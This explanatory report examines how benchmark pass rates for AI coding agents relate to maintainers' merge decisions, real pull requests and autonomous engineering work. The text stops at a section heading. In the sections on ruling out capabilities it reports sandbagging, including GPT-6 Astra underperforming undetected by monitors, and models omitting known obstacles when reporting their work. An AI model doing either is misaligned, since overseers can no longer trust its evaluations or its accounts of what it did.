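| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact minutes are unreliable because SWE-bench Verified covers too narrow a range of task lengths, so the researchers had to extrapolate. They do consider the difference in level between the two columns reliable.

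The gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it's hard to tell whether pytest has higher standards or that reviewer does.

### Why the maintainers said no

Each rejection has one main reason: the patch doesn't fix the problem, it breaks other code, or its code quality is poor, for example because it is needlessly long or doesn't match the project's style. The retry patch with the second helper would be rejected for code quality. Some of the other rejected patches passed only because the tests were weak, so the gap includes ordinary grading errors as well as differences in standards.

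The mix of reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches that did not do what was required. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on 3.7 Sonnet's merge rate, but many of its patches had moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for code quality, which is progress that the merge rate doesn't measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models of its time, which probably explains why its time horizon by the maintainers' standard was much shorter than Sonnet 4.5's even though their test scores were close.

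### Whether the gap grew

Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5, which is weak evidence that the gap was growing. Leaving out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not state of the art at its release, cuts the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap appeared to shrink in scikit-learn. METR draws no firm conclusion about the trend.

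A post on the blog Entropic Thoughts drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared several curves by Brier score, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. A constant merge rate scored 0.0100 and a gentle upward slope scored 0.0129. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, because a flat line can easily beat a sloping one by chance. The data also end in September 2025, so they don't cover models released since. The author mentions claims that newer models were better, but points out that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

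### What the study's limits leave standing

METR lists several limits of its study. It used one harness and part of one benchmark. The issues were old, so the maintainers might have recognized the human changes as ones they had already merged. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The reference patches also average only about 17 changed lines, so the results may not apply to larger changes.

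The most important limitation is that the models got one attempt and no review comments. Human authors usually revise a pull request after review, and the 47 human changes in the baseline were the versions merged at the end of that process. A fairer baseline would use the first version each engineer submitted, and maintainers might well have sent many of those back too. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

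The study still gives good evidence that a passing first draft from a 2024 or 2025 model often needed more work before a maintainer would merge it. It didn't measure how long that work would take. Removing a duplicated helper is quick, but a patch that doesn't fix the bug may have to be rewritten.

### FrontierCode

Paying maintainers to review every patch is slow, and the results are hard to repeat with new models. Cognition tried to write maintainers' standards into the grading when it launched FrontierCode in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for 36 repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task. The original benchmark had 150 tasks, of which the hardest 100 were called Main and the hardest 50 Diamond.

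A model gets a short description of the task, along with the project's guidelines on testing and style. Several kinds of check then grade its patch. In the retry task, they might work like this:

- Hidden tests make every read fail. If the model has named its error TooManyRetriesError, a language model can adapt the tests to that name.
- Commands build the program and run its style checks.
- The grading software runs the model's own tests on the starting state, where they must fail. A test that passes on the broken loader would not have caught the bug.
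- A scope check limits which files the patch touches and how large it is, so the reordered imports could count against it.
- A language model reads the patch against written criteria, such as whether it reuses the existing retry helper.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop a merge, and as a non-blocker otherwise. A patch passes if it meets every blocker. A passing patch is scored by the share of the available weight it earns across all criteria, and a failing patch scores zero, so a model's score cannot exceed its pass rate. If a model passes 50% of the tasks and its passing patches earn 80% of the available weight on average, it scores 40%. Readers who treat that score as the share of patches that meet every blocker, and so could be merged, will underestimate the model.

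Some blockers are quite demanding. One task asks for a function called LOG_WARNING, to be used wherever the program prints a warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, but the message would be split up if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its output. A blocker requires the whole message to go through the function, so FrontierCode gives the patch a zero even though it works. A maintainer might well insist on the same change, but in a real review it would be one comment and a quick fix.

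### Current FrontierCode results

In June, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the benchmark in late October. The new version has tasks from more repositories, 43% more blockers, and reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. It also adds criteria for thoroughness, such as whether the model also fixes the same bug in similar code that the task text doesn't mention. Each score below is for the model's best reasoning setting.

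| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

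The top two models scored about 10 points lower on the new version, while the others scored 19 to 27 points lower. Models that had almost equal scores on the older tasks now have very different ones, apparently because of the stricter criteria or the larger changes.

In 80% of the tasks, the new reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle faults in the merged versions, and in one case a security vulnerability. So some changes that maintainers accepted might fail FrontierCode's blockers. We could test this by grading the original merged changes in the same way as the models' patches, as METR did with its human baseline. The June launch post doesn't include those scores, so we can't tell whether 45.5% is far below what a good contributor would score or fairly close to it.

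Cognition makes a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check the criteria. Its claim that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro comes from its own analysis. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". It also notes that different models ran in different harnesses, including Devin, so the scores compare combinations of model and harness.

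The results show no clear sign that the company tilted them in its own favour. SWE-2, which appears from its name to be the company's own model, fell from third to sixth among these eight models in the new version. But a benchmark that rewards careful, well-scoped patches also helps promote a product built to produce them, and the company chose which faults count as blockers.

### What happens to agents' real pull requests

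Coding agents also open pull requests in public projects, where maintainers decide whether to merge them. Two studies draw on AIDev, a public dataset that labels pull requests by the agent that opened them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, including 4,027 by people. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 fixes meant to make software faster or less wasteful. Maintainers had merged 625 and rejected 480, and 157 were still open, so 57% of the closed fixes had been merged.

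The table combines the two. The merged shares in the second column are calculated from Kraishan's counts, and the total includes pull requests that were still open.

| Author | All pull requests: merged, of those opened | Merged changes: reverted within 90 days | Performance fixes: merged, of those closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 73% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 42% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 73% |
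| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 30% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Google Jules | Not studied | Not studied | 73% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | Not studied |

Much of this difference between agents comes from who decides whether to merge, so it shouldn't be read as a simple ranking. Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the pull request comes from the user's own account. Qi and colleagues found that, of the pull requests that were merged, these users had merged 81% to 95% themselves. They merged 209 fixes within an hour of opening them, and 97% of those had no written comment from anyone.

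One of these quick merges was in wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio. Codex wrote a fix meant to store calculated data so the program wouldn't have to compute it again. The owner merged it four minutes later without comment, but the new code never stores the data for decoded audio, so the program still recomputes it every time.

Rejections can be just as uninformative. Nobody gave a reason for 61% of them. Devin closed 37 of its own fixes with a standard message about inactivity, often without any human reply. A project's history with agents predicted the outcome better than the content of the fix did. Projects that had merged few of their earlier agent pull requests merged about 33% of the new fixes, compared with 84% for projects that had merged nearly all of them.

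Qi and colleagues also reran 30 merged fixes. Of these, 18 delivered the promised improvement, three improved speed by less than promised, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. The researchers chose fixes that were practical to measure, so the sample doesn't represent all merged fixes, but it does show that maintainers merge changes that don't work as described. Similarly, *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring changes, including many that introduced new warnings from an automated style checker. METR's reviewers and FrontierCode may therefore be stricter than many real projects.

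Some reviewers are stricter with AI code, though. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they were to accept changes without asking for more explanation if the changes had passed the automated checks. For refactoring, 146 were less willing to accept the AI version than the human one, and 21 were more willing. METR's reviewers didn't know which patches came from models, so this attitude should have affected its results less than it affects real pull requests.

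### How far to trust the revert rates

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier change, so a high revert rate could mean that bad code got through review. Kraishan found that projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's. They reverted Devin's somewhat more often than people's, and the other three agents' at close to the human rate.

The measure is rough. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages that looked like reverts. This misses code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. It could also count a revert of someone else's change to the same file. That would penalize agents that work on busy files, and it might help explain why even the human rate is as high as 11.5%.

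The comparison with people also mixes different projects. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, and only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from those repositories. The Codex revert rate alone covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them come from projects with no human changes in the comparison. Developers also choose which tasks to give each agent. If they give Codex simple, low-risk work, few of its changes will need reverting.

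Other studies of merged agent code disagree with each other, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tried to find out why. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 215 repositories and tested how soon someone changed or deleted them, using 88 combinations of methods. Code from Copilot and other agents that a developer supervises lasted longer than human code under nearly all of them. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only three did, which is no more than chance would produce. They didn't test revert rates, but Kraishan's analysis doesn't account for repositories in this way, so Devin's higher revert rate could have the same problem.

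### Why the rates have different denominators

A benchmark pass rate and a real merge rate may both be 57%, but they have different denominators. The pass rate is the number of successes divided by all the tasks the benchmark's builder selected, so failed attempts stay in the total. The merge rate is the number of merged changes divided by the number of pull requests opened, or by the number since closed. If a developer discards an agent's work without opening a pull request, the merge rate doesn't include that failure.

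Suppose a team gives an agent 100 tasks. Developers discard 40 of the results and open pull requests for the other 60. Reviewers merge 45, reject 5 and haven't decided on 10. The team could report a merge rate of 90% of closed pull requests, 75% of opened pull requests or 45% of tasks. Only the last figure, like a benchmark score, is a share of all the tasks attempted. A company's count of merged AI-written code leaves out the number of attempts, so it can rise even if the agents fail more often.

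The numerators also differ, because a benchmark success is the model's own unrevised work, while people often help with a real pull request before it is merged. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier audit of 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents. In 21.8% of them, both a person and the agent had made substantial changes, and in another 6.2% the work was mainly human.

Real merge rates can also understate an agent's ability. Every benchmark task comes from a change that a project wanted, but an agent's pull request may propose something nobody asked for. A maintainer may also close a good pull request because another change has replaced it or because nobody has time to review it.

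A company could make a fairer comparison by recording every task it gives an agent, including abandoned ones, and how much people edited the result before merging it. It could then run the same agent on a benchmark of the company's own merged changes and check whether the tasks the agent passes resemble those where engineers accept its work with little or no editing.

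## What a pass rate says about autonomous engineering

Suppose the company with the data loader builds a benchmark from 100 of its merged changes, and a model reproduces 56 of them. A manager might conclude that the model can do 56% of the engineers' work. That follows only if all of these are true:

- The 100 changes are typical of what the engineers do.
- The solved tasks took engineers as long, on average, as the unsolved ones.
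- The task text leaves out anything an engineer had to spend time finding out.
- The team can tell which attempts worked without much effort.
- The team would merge the ones that did.

The first assumption is doubtful, because a benchmark of merged changes leaves out abandoned and untested work, as well as work that doesn't change the code, such as reviewing a colleague's design or deciding what to build next. So the 56% is at best a share of the coding. Some arithmetic shows how much the other assumptions matter.

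### Tasks and hours

If 80 of 100 changes took an engineer one hour each and the other 20 took eight hours each, the original work took 80 + 160 = 240 hours. A model that solves 65% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones solves 52 + 4 = 56 tasks. Those tasks account for 52 + 32 = 84 hours, so a pass rate of 56% corresponds to 35% of the engineering time.

In general, if the model solves task *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the task takes an engineer *h<sub>i</sub>* hours, then

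share of hours = Σ*p<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*h<sub>i</sub>* = pass rate + cov(*p*, *h*) / mean(*h*).

The covariance, cov(*p*, *h*), is negative when the model does worse on longer tasks. Here it is −0.504, and dividing it by the mean task length of 2.4 hours gives a correction of −0.21, or −21 percentage points. The two shares are equal only if success is uncorrelated with task length.

Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR's time horizons depend on that pattern, and OpenAI's debugging results showed it too. But some long tasks are merely tedious. Renaming a function in 300 files might take a person all day but be easy for a model. At a company with many changes like that, the pass rate could understate the share of engineering hours the model can handle.

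Few companies could do this calculation from their existing records, because the time between the first commit and the merge includes nights, meetings and waiting for a reviewer. Asking engineers to estimate the hours is probably better, if they do so before seeing which tasks the model solved.

### What people still have to do

The 84 hours include some work the model did not do. For example, if an engineer spent half of an eight-hour task finding that the retry loop was at fault, and the task text includes an instruction to limit the retries, the model has reproduced only the other half of the work.

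Someone also has to check whether each attempt worked, including the 44 that failed. Hidden tests do this automatically in a benchmark, but on new work they don't exist yet, because the engineer who makes a change usually writes its tests. A reviewer would also send back some of the changes that pass, about half of them in METR's study even after allowing for the reviewers' strictness.

Failed attempts can save time too, because even a poor draft can show an engineer where to start. The table gives invented but fairly ordinary numbers for each of these.

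| Adjustment | Hours saved | Share of 240 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original time for the 56 solved tasks | 84 | 35% |
| The task text supplied half the work on the four solved long tasks | 68 | 28% |
| An engineer spends 15 minutes checking each of the 100 attempts | 43 | 18% |
| Half of the 56 passing changes need 30 minutes of repair | 29 | 12% |
| Each of the 16 failed drafts on long tasks saves two hours | 61 | 25% |

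The time needed per attempt varies by team. A team with good automated checks might need five minutes, while one working on payment software might need an hour. Depending on these times, the same 56% pass rate could mean that engineers save an eighth, a quarter, or more than a third of their coding time.

### Using a low score to rule a capability out

OpenAI made a more cautious inference from its pull request tests. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide which capabilities need extra safeguards, has a High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) and its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex both define this threshold as the equivalent of a "performant mid-career research engineer". In both cards, OpenAI concluded from its tests that it could rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

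The reasoning seems to be that an engineer at this level can change her company's code when someone describes the change to her. A model that usually fails at this can't do her job, however good it is at other things, so a low pass rate can rule the capability out. A high pass rate can't establish it, because the model might still be unable to choose an experiment or work out why a training run has gone wrong. On this reasoning, the tasks don't have to represent the whole job, as long as anyone with the job could do them.

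The argument is sound, but applying it requires knowing what the engineer would score. OpenAI hasn't published a human score for these tests, and faulty tests could make it low. Suppose the hidden tests have the error rates used earlier, rejecting 20% of correct changes and accepting 10% of wrong ones. An engineer who gets 85% of the tasks right would score 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 70%. A model that scored 65% would look far from perfect but be only about five points behind her. OpenAI may know from internal checks that its tests are better than this, but readers don't, so they can't tell how low a score has to be before it rules anything out.

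In March, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking "performs slightly higher than comparison models" on Monorepo-Bench, and by July the benchmark was close to saturation. A nearly saturated test can't rule out much, because a good engineer would also get close to the maximum score. So the pull request tasks probably contributed less and less to OpenAI's conclusion, although the company never said how it weighed them against its other tests.

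A low score is also weak evidence if the model performed below its ability, either because of a poor harness or because it underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In the March card, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.4 an incentive to do badly on a set of questions, and its accuracy fell by six percentage points. That drop is too small to make a capable engineer look incapable, and the model did not sandbag without an explicit goal that rewarded failure. By September the concern was more serious, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing. Testers had pushed the model to evade monitoring, so this doesn't show that it held back on ordinary coding tests, but a low score from a recent model now needs more supporting evidence than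 it used to.

### Problems that held up a team

The March card also has results for OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the set of 20 past problems that each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. Some of the problems affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the code and the files left over from the runs and must explain what went wrong. The cause may be a subtle bug, or the only clue may be an odd training measurement.

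GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score, 8.33%. GPT-5.4, released almost three months later, did not score higher. Since 8.33% of 20 problems is 1.67 problems, the score must be an average over several attempts. Five successes in 60 attempts, three per problem, would give 8.33%.

Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A both come from work inside OpenAI, but they give the model different starting points. For the retry task, Monorepo-Bench would supply a description of the change, while OpenAI-Proof Q&A would supply several days of logs from hanging jobs and ask for the cause. Models that scored near the maximum on described changes by July had scored near the minimum on undescribed problems in March. Four months of progress at the current rate may explain part of the difference in scores, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

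The comparison is still imperfect because OpenAI selected the 20 problems for their difficulty and, as far as we know, didn't select the pull requests that way. It also later found that some of the problems were unsolvable under the test's conditions. If half of the 20 were unsolvable, the best model would have solved 17% of the rest, which is still low.

The bigger difficulty is that a human comparison is missing here too. The people who solved these problems worked as a team, had more than a day, and could presumably run new experiments. A mid-career engineer working alone from old logs might fail on most of them. The 8.33% result is good evidence that the models couldn't replace the team, but weaker evidence than it seems that they were less capable than one mid-career engineer.

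### The first released model to reach High

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI calls Astra its first externally released model to meet it, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier.

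OpenAI used the same five tests as for GPT-5.6, which did not include replicating pull requests. It labels the debugging test and KernelGen 1P "Initial Stage" and the other three "Secondary Stage".

Some other benchmarks resemble engineers' work more closely than pull request tasks do. According to OpenAI's September card, for example, a model in the machine-learning competitions of MLE-Bench Revised can submit up to three times and sees its score on the test data each time. Engineers can usually see whether something worked and try again, but a model replicating a pull request gets no feedback from the hidden tests.

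Still, neither a high score on five tests nor a high pass rate on pull requests can establish that a model equals a research engineer. All five tests give the model a goal that someone else has chosen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers the tests too few to give a great picture of the model's abilities, but good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally. That seems about right, because internal use covers parts of the job that are hard to turn into a test, though outsiders can't verify OpenAI's account of it.

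In the March card, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.4 could act autonomously over long periods. It based this partly on its use of similar models inside the company, which had trouble staying coherent and keeping to a goal.

OpenAI also found, in results on GPT-6.2 quoted in thezvi, that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. The engineer in the example above spent 15 minutes checking each attempt, and she will need longer if she can't trust the model's account of what it did.

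### Whole requirements instead of single changes

A company could reduce some of these problems by testing on larger pieces of work. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does this with PACE-Bench, which has 43 tasks from the production code of Alibaba's shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. Each task gives the agent a product requirement document, which sets out what a feature must do, including business rules and unusual cases. The median reference change has 1,465 lines in 15 files, over ten times as many lines as the average in SWE-Bench Pro.

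The researchers split the 43 documents into 750 requirements, and experts in the business checked each one. Names that appear only in the original code can't become requirements, so a model doesn't lose credit for choosing its own name for an error, such as TooManyRetriesError. Software first looks for clear violations and collects the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges whether the model fully met each requirement (one point), partly met it (half a point) or missed it. Some requirements carry more weight than others, and a model completely delivers a task if its weighted score is at least 95 out of 100 and it missed no requirement.

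| Model, in the same harness | Average score out of 100 | Tasks completely delivered, of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1 | 6 (14.0%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.8 | 4 (9.3%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 66.7 | 3 (7.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 3 (7.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.0 | 4 (9.3%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, also delivered six of the 43 tasks (14.0%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 27%. The researchers didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

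The scores in the two columns are so different partly because a task has about 17 requirements on average. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all 17 only about 17% of the time (0.9<sup>17</sup>). A model can therefore meet most requirements and still have a low rate of complete delivery. The scores don't measure how long the missing part would take to add, which could be ten minutes or two days.

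Code that was incomplete, or that the model never connected to the rest of the program, accounted for 72% of the lost credit. In the retry example, the model might write a correct function for limiting retries, but no other code calls it. An engineer who notices this can fix it quickly, but the missing call is easy to overlook in a change of 1,465 lines because the function itself looks finished.

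Liu and colleagues found that scores correlated only weakly with the number of changed lines, changed files and requirements. How much the model had to infer mattered more. The eight main models averaged 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the requirements were implicit in the document, and 56.8 on tasks where more than half were. This fits the contrast between OpenAI's two tests. It also suggests that the weighting example would need to account for more than hours to predict where a model fails, since a long task with everything spelled out may be easier than a short one with a vague request.

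The results also varied from run to run. Qwen3.7-Max attempted the whole set three times and fully delivered four tasks at least once, but only two of them every time. An engineer who gives work to the model wants to know which two, and she can't learn that from the average.

PACE-Bench also gives models some hidden help. Its tasks come from conversations in which developers worked with a coding agent until they accepted the code. The researchers combined each developer's requests into one document, which for 32 of the 43 tasks included clarifications the developer made later in the conversation. The model gets these clarifications at the start, though the developer may not have thought of them until she saw a first attempt. Agents working alone would therefore probably do worse on the original requests.

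The grading looks fairly reliable. Three technical annotators agreed with the judge on 95.2% of the requirements for one model, although they reviewed its verdicts and evidence instead of grading from scratch, which tends to raise agreement. The original accepted changes scored 98.35 on average, so high scores are achievable.

Those accepted changes also give some indication of how much a person adds. A developer and an agent produced all 43 together, while the best model, working alone from a clearer statement of the task, completed six. The comparison is biased in the developers' favor because the researchers only used conversations that ended in accepted code. Still, an agent that rarely finishes such work alone can contribute to it.

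### What companies report about actual work

Benchmark designers have to guess what people contribute, but companies that use agents every day can measure it. Some have published figures, though most of these figures come from firms that sell the models.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. We can't tell from this share who had the idea or how much correcting Claude needed. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic came closer to describing autonomy, estimating that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, as of August.

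The two figures cover different kinds of work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so we shouldn't divide one by the other. But the gap is wide even though the 26% is three months more recent. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. In May, when Claude was already writing most of the code, the share it led was presumably between the February figure and 26%. A model can evidently write most of a company's code long before it leads most of the work.

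In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A benchmark of merged changes doesn't allow any intervention. If OpenAI's agents succeeded on 70% of such tasks, a hypothetical figure, they would have succeeded without help on less than 35%.

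If agents could take over a large share of engineering, we would expect companies to finish more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A simple formula can explain a gap of that size. If writing code is a fraction *f* of the work behind a release and AI makes it *s* times faster, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). An increase of 180% means *s* = 2.8, and output rises by 30% if *f* is about 0.36. With that value of *f*, even instantaneous coding would raise output by only 56%. This is only an illustration, because the 180% is an upper figure, more activity isn't the same as faster coding, and developers might also put more into each release. But it shows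 how an AI model could pass every task in a benchmark of merged changes and still leave most of the schedule unchanged.

Alibaba's figures are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues report that between February and August, the monthly median share of the agent's code that developers adopted rose from 65% to 86%, and the average time to deliver a requirement fell from 30 days to 14. Engineers were using PACE-Bench to improve the platform's harness during this period, but those changes can't explain all of the improvement, because three successive versions with the same model raised the benchmark score by only 3.7 points. There was also no comparison group. Developers may have become better at using the agent or given it more suitable work, and the requirements may have become smaller.

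### Two ways to read a high score

People who take high pass rates as a sign of near-autonomy have a reasonable case, because the tests are in some ways harsher than the job. The model usually gets a single attempt, while at work it can ask questions and respond to a reviewer, and a team can run it again overnight for a few dollars. On this view, the pass rate is closer to a floor on what the model can do at work. If the model already gets most changes right unaided, a few comments from an engineer might help it fix most of the others, and Alibaba's developers did get their changes accepted by working this way. Autonomy may also follow soon after high scores. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months at Anthropic would fit that, if its ratings are roughly right.

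On a more skeptical reading, a pass rate measures only the stage of the work that begins after someone has decided what to change and described it. Once a model is good at that stage, further gains make little difference, because people spend most of their time on the other stages. OpenAI's models seem to have reached this point on its pull request tasks while still failing to diagnose most of the problems that had held up its teams. On this view, a company would learn very little about how many engineers it needs from a rise from 80% to 95% on such a benchmark.

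The evidence favours the skeptical reading of what a pass rate measures now. The stages it leaves out may not stay difficult for long, and OpenAI's judgment about GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that at least some of them have become easier. For a company deciding how much work to hand over, the most useful number would be how many minutes people spend on each successful change, from writing the request to approving the result. A count of interventions is less useful because it treats a one-line answer the same as an afternoon of debugging.

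## Comparing pass rates across model generations

Suppose last year's model solved 52% of the tasks in the data loader company's benchmark and this year's model solves 56%. The company can credit the four points to the new model only if it tested both models the same way and the gain is larger than chance would produce. Comparisons of published scores often fail one of these conditions, and sometimes both.

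### What has to stay the same

A pass rate depends on the tasks, the tests, the task text, the harness, the tools, the limits on effort and tokens, and the number of attempts. Each of these differs between some published results. Several of the clearest examples come from OpenAI's hacking tests, but the same differences can affect pass rates on pull request tasks.

OpenAI's Cyber Range is a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into. In December 2025 it had 11 scenarios, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of them (81.8%). By February OpenAI had added four more. The model failed all four, so its score fell to 9 out of 15 (60%), although it was no worse than before. The new GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% on the same 15 scenarios, 20 points higher than the older model, but comparing its score with the December figure would suggest no progress.

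Between those two cards, OpenAI also repaired one of the scenarios, closing an unintended route that GPT-5.2-Codex had used to pass it in December. The February table still shows a pass for the older model but a fail for GPT-5.3-Codex, which did better overall. OpenAI may have rerun the older model on the repaired scenario, or it may have kept the result from the easier version. If it kept the old result, the two models' results on this scenario aren't comparable. A company would have the same problem if it fixed a hidden test but kept the old grades.

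Hints in the task text can also determine whether a model passes. Another scenario requires the model to reverse-engineer a program to find its vulnerability. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the necessary memory addresses, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. Including the name ReadLimitError in the text of the retry task could make as much difference.

A model's pass rate can depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports that o3-mini solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified with a public harness called Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging files. The two runs used slightly different versions of the model, but that difference is probably too small to explain the 22-point gap. The older o1 scored 48% with Agentless, which is nine points above o3-mini's score with the same harness but 13 below its score with the internal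 tools. Recent models can be just as sensitive to the harness. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which quotes the benchmark's maker, that model scored 63% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99% in another.

On OpenAI PRs, o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that this was largely due to problems with tool use. The model kept calling a nonexistent "bash" tool instead of the Python tool it had, despite repeated corrections. If its successor had scored 20%, some of that gain would have come from calling the right tool.

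OpenAI changed its effort setting for PaperBench between two system cards in December 2025. It ran GPT-5.2 Thinking at high effort, and the model scored one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then ran GPT-5.2-Codex at extra high effort, and that model beat both. If OpenAI reused the older models' scores from the earlier card, the extra effort could explain some of the lead. Token limits also affect scores. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its shorter hacking tasks, and performance was still improving at that limit.

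The number of attempts can shrink or widen the gap between two models' pass rates. On SRE-Bench, where models work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra with one attempt and 99.2% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% with one and 68.7% with four. Astra leads by 32 points when each model gets one attempt, but by 19 when Astra gets one and Sol gets four.

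Scores with the same pass@1 label can be calculated differently. With Agentless, OpenAI made five attempts per task and averaged the results of only those that produced a patch. A model with two passing patches, one failing patch and two attempts without a patch would score 2/3 for the task, instead of the 2/5 it would get if all five attempts counted.

### Which of OpenAI's scores line up

OpenAI's pull request scores appear mostly in charts, but its descriptions are enough to judge which comparisons are reasonable.

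| Scores | What differs or is unknown | Can we compare them? |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4.5, early 2025 | o3-mini kept calling a missing tool | Not as a measure of coding ability |
| GPT-4.5 and deep research, February 2025 | The harness may differ | Yes, as whole systems |
| Deep research, February 2025, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Ten months of possible changes to the tasks and harness | Not without a rerun |
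| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Effort | Yes, for their order |
| The two GPT-5.2 models and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The test's name, and perhaps its tasks | Only if OpenAI reran the older models or kept the same tasks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, February to April 2026 | Harness, effort and token limits | Probably, but the gaps are small |

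The last row covers the longest stretch in which the benchmark kept the same name and description. But OpenAI reported only a slight lead for GPT-5.4 Thinking and, later, for GPT-5.5, and either lead could be due to chance.

Comparing two models in the same chart is usually safer than comparing two in different cards, but OpenAI doesn't always rerun the older model. In the GPT-4.5 card, it reused earlier scores for o1 and GPT-4o. For a content-safety test in the GPT-5.2 card, it instead used the latest versions of its earlier models and warned that their scores might differ slightly from those at launch.

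### How much could be luck

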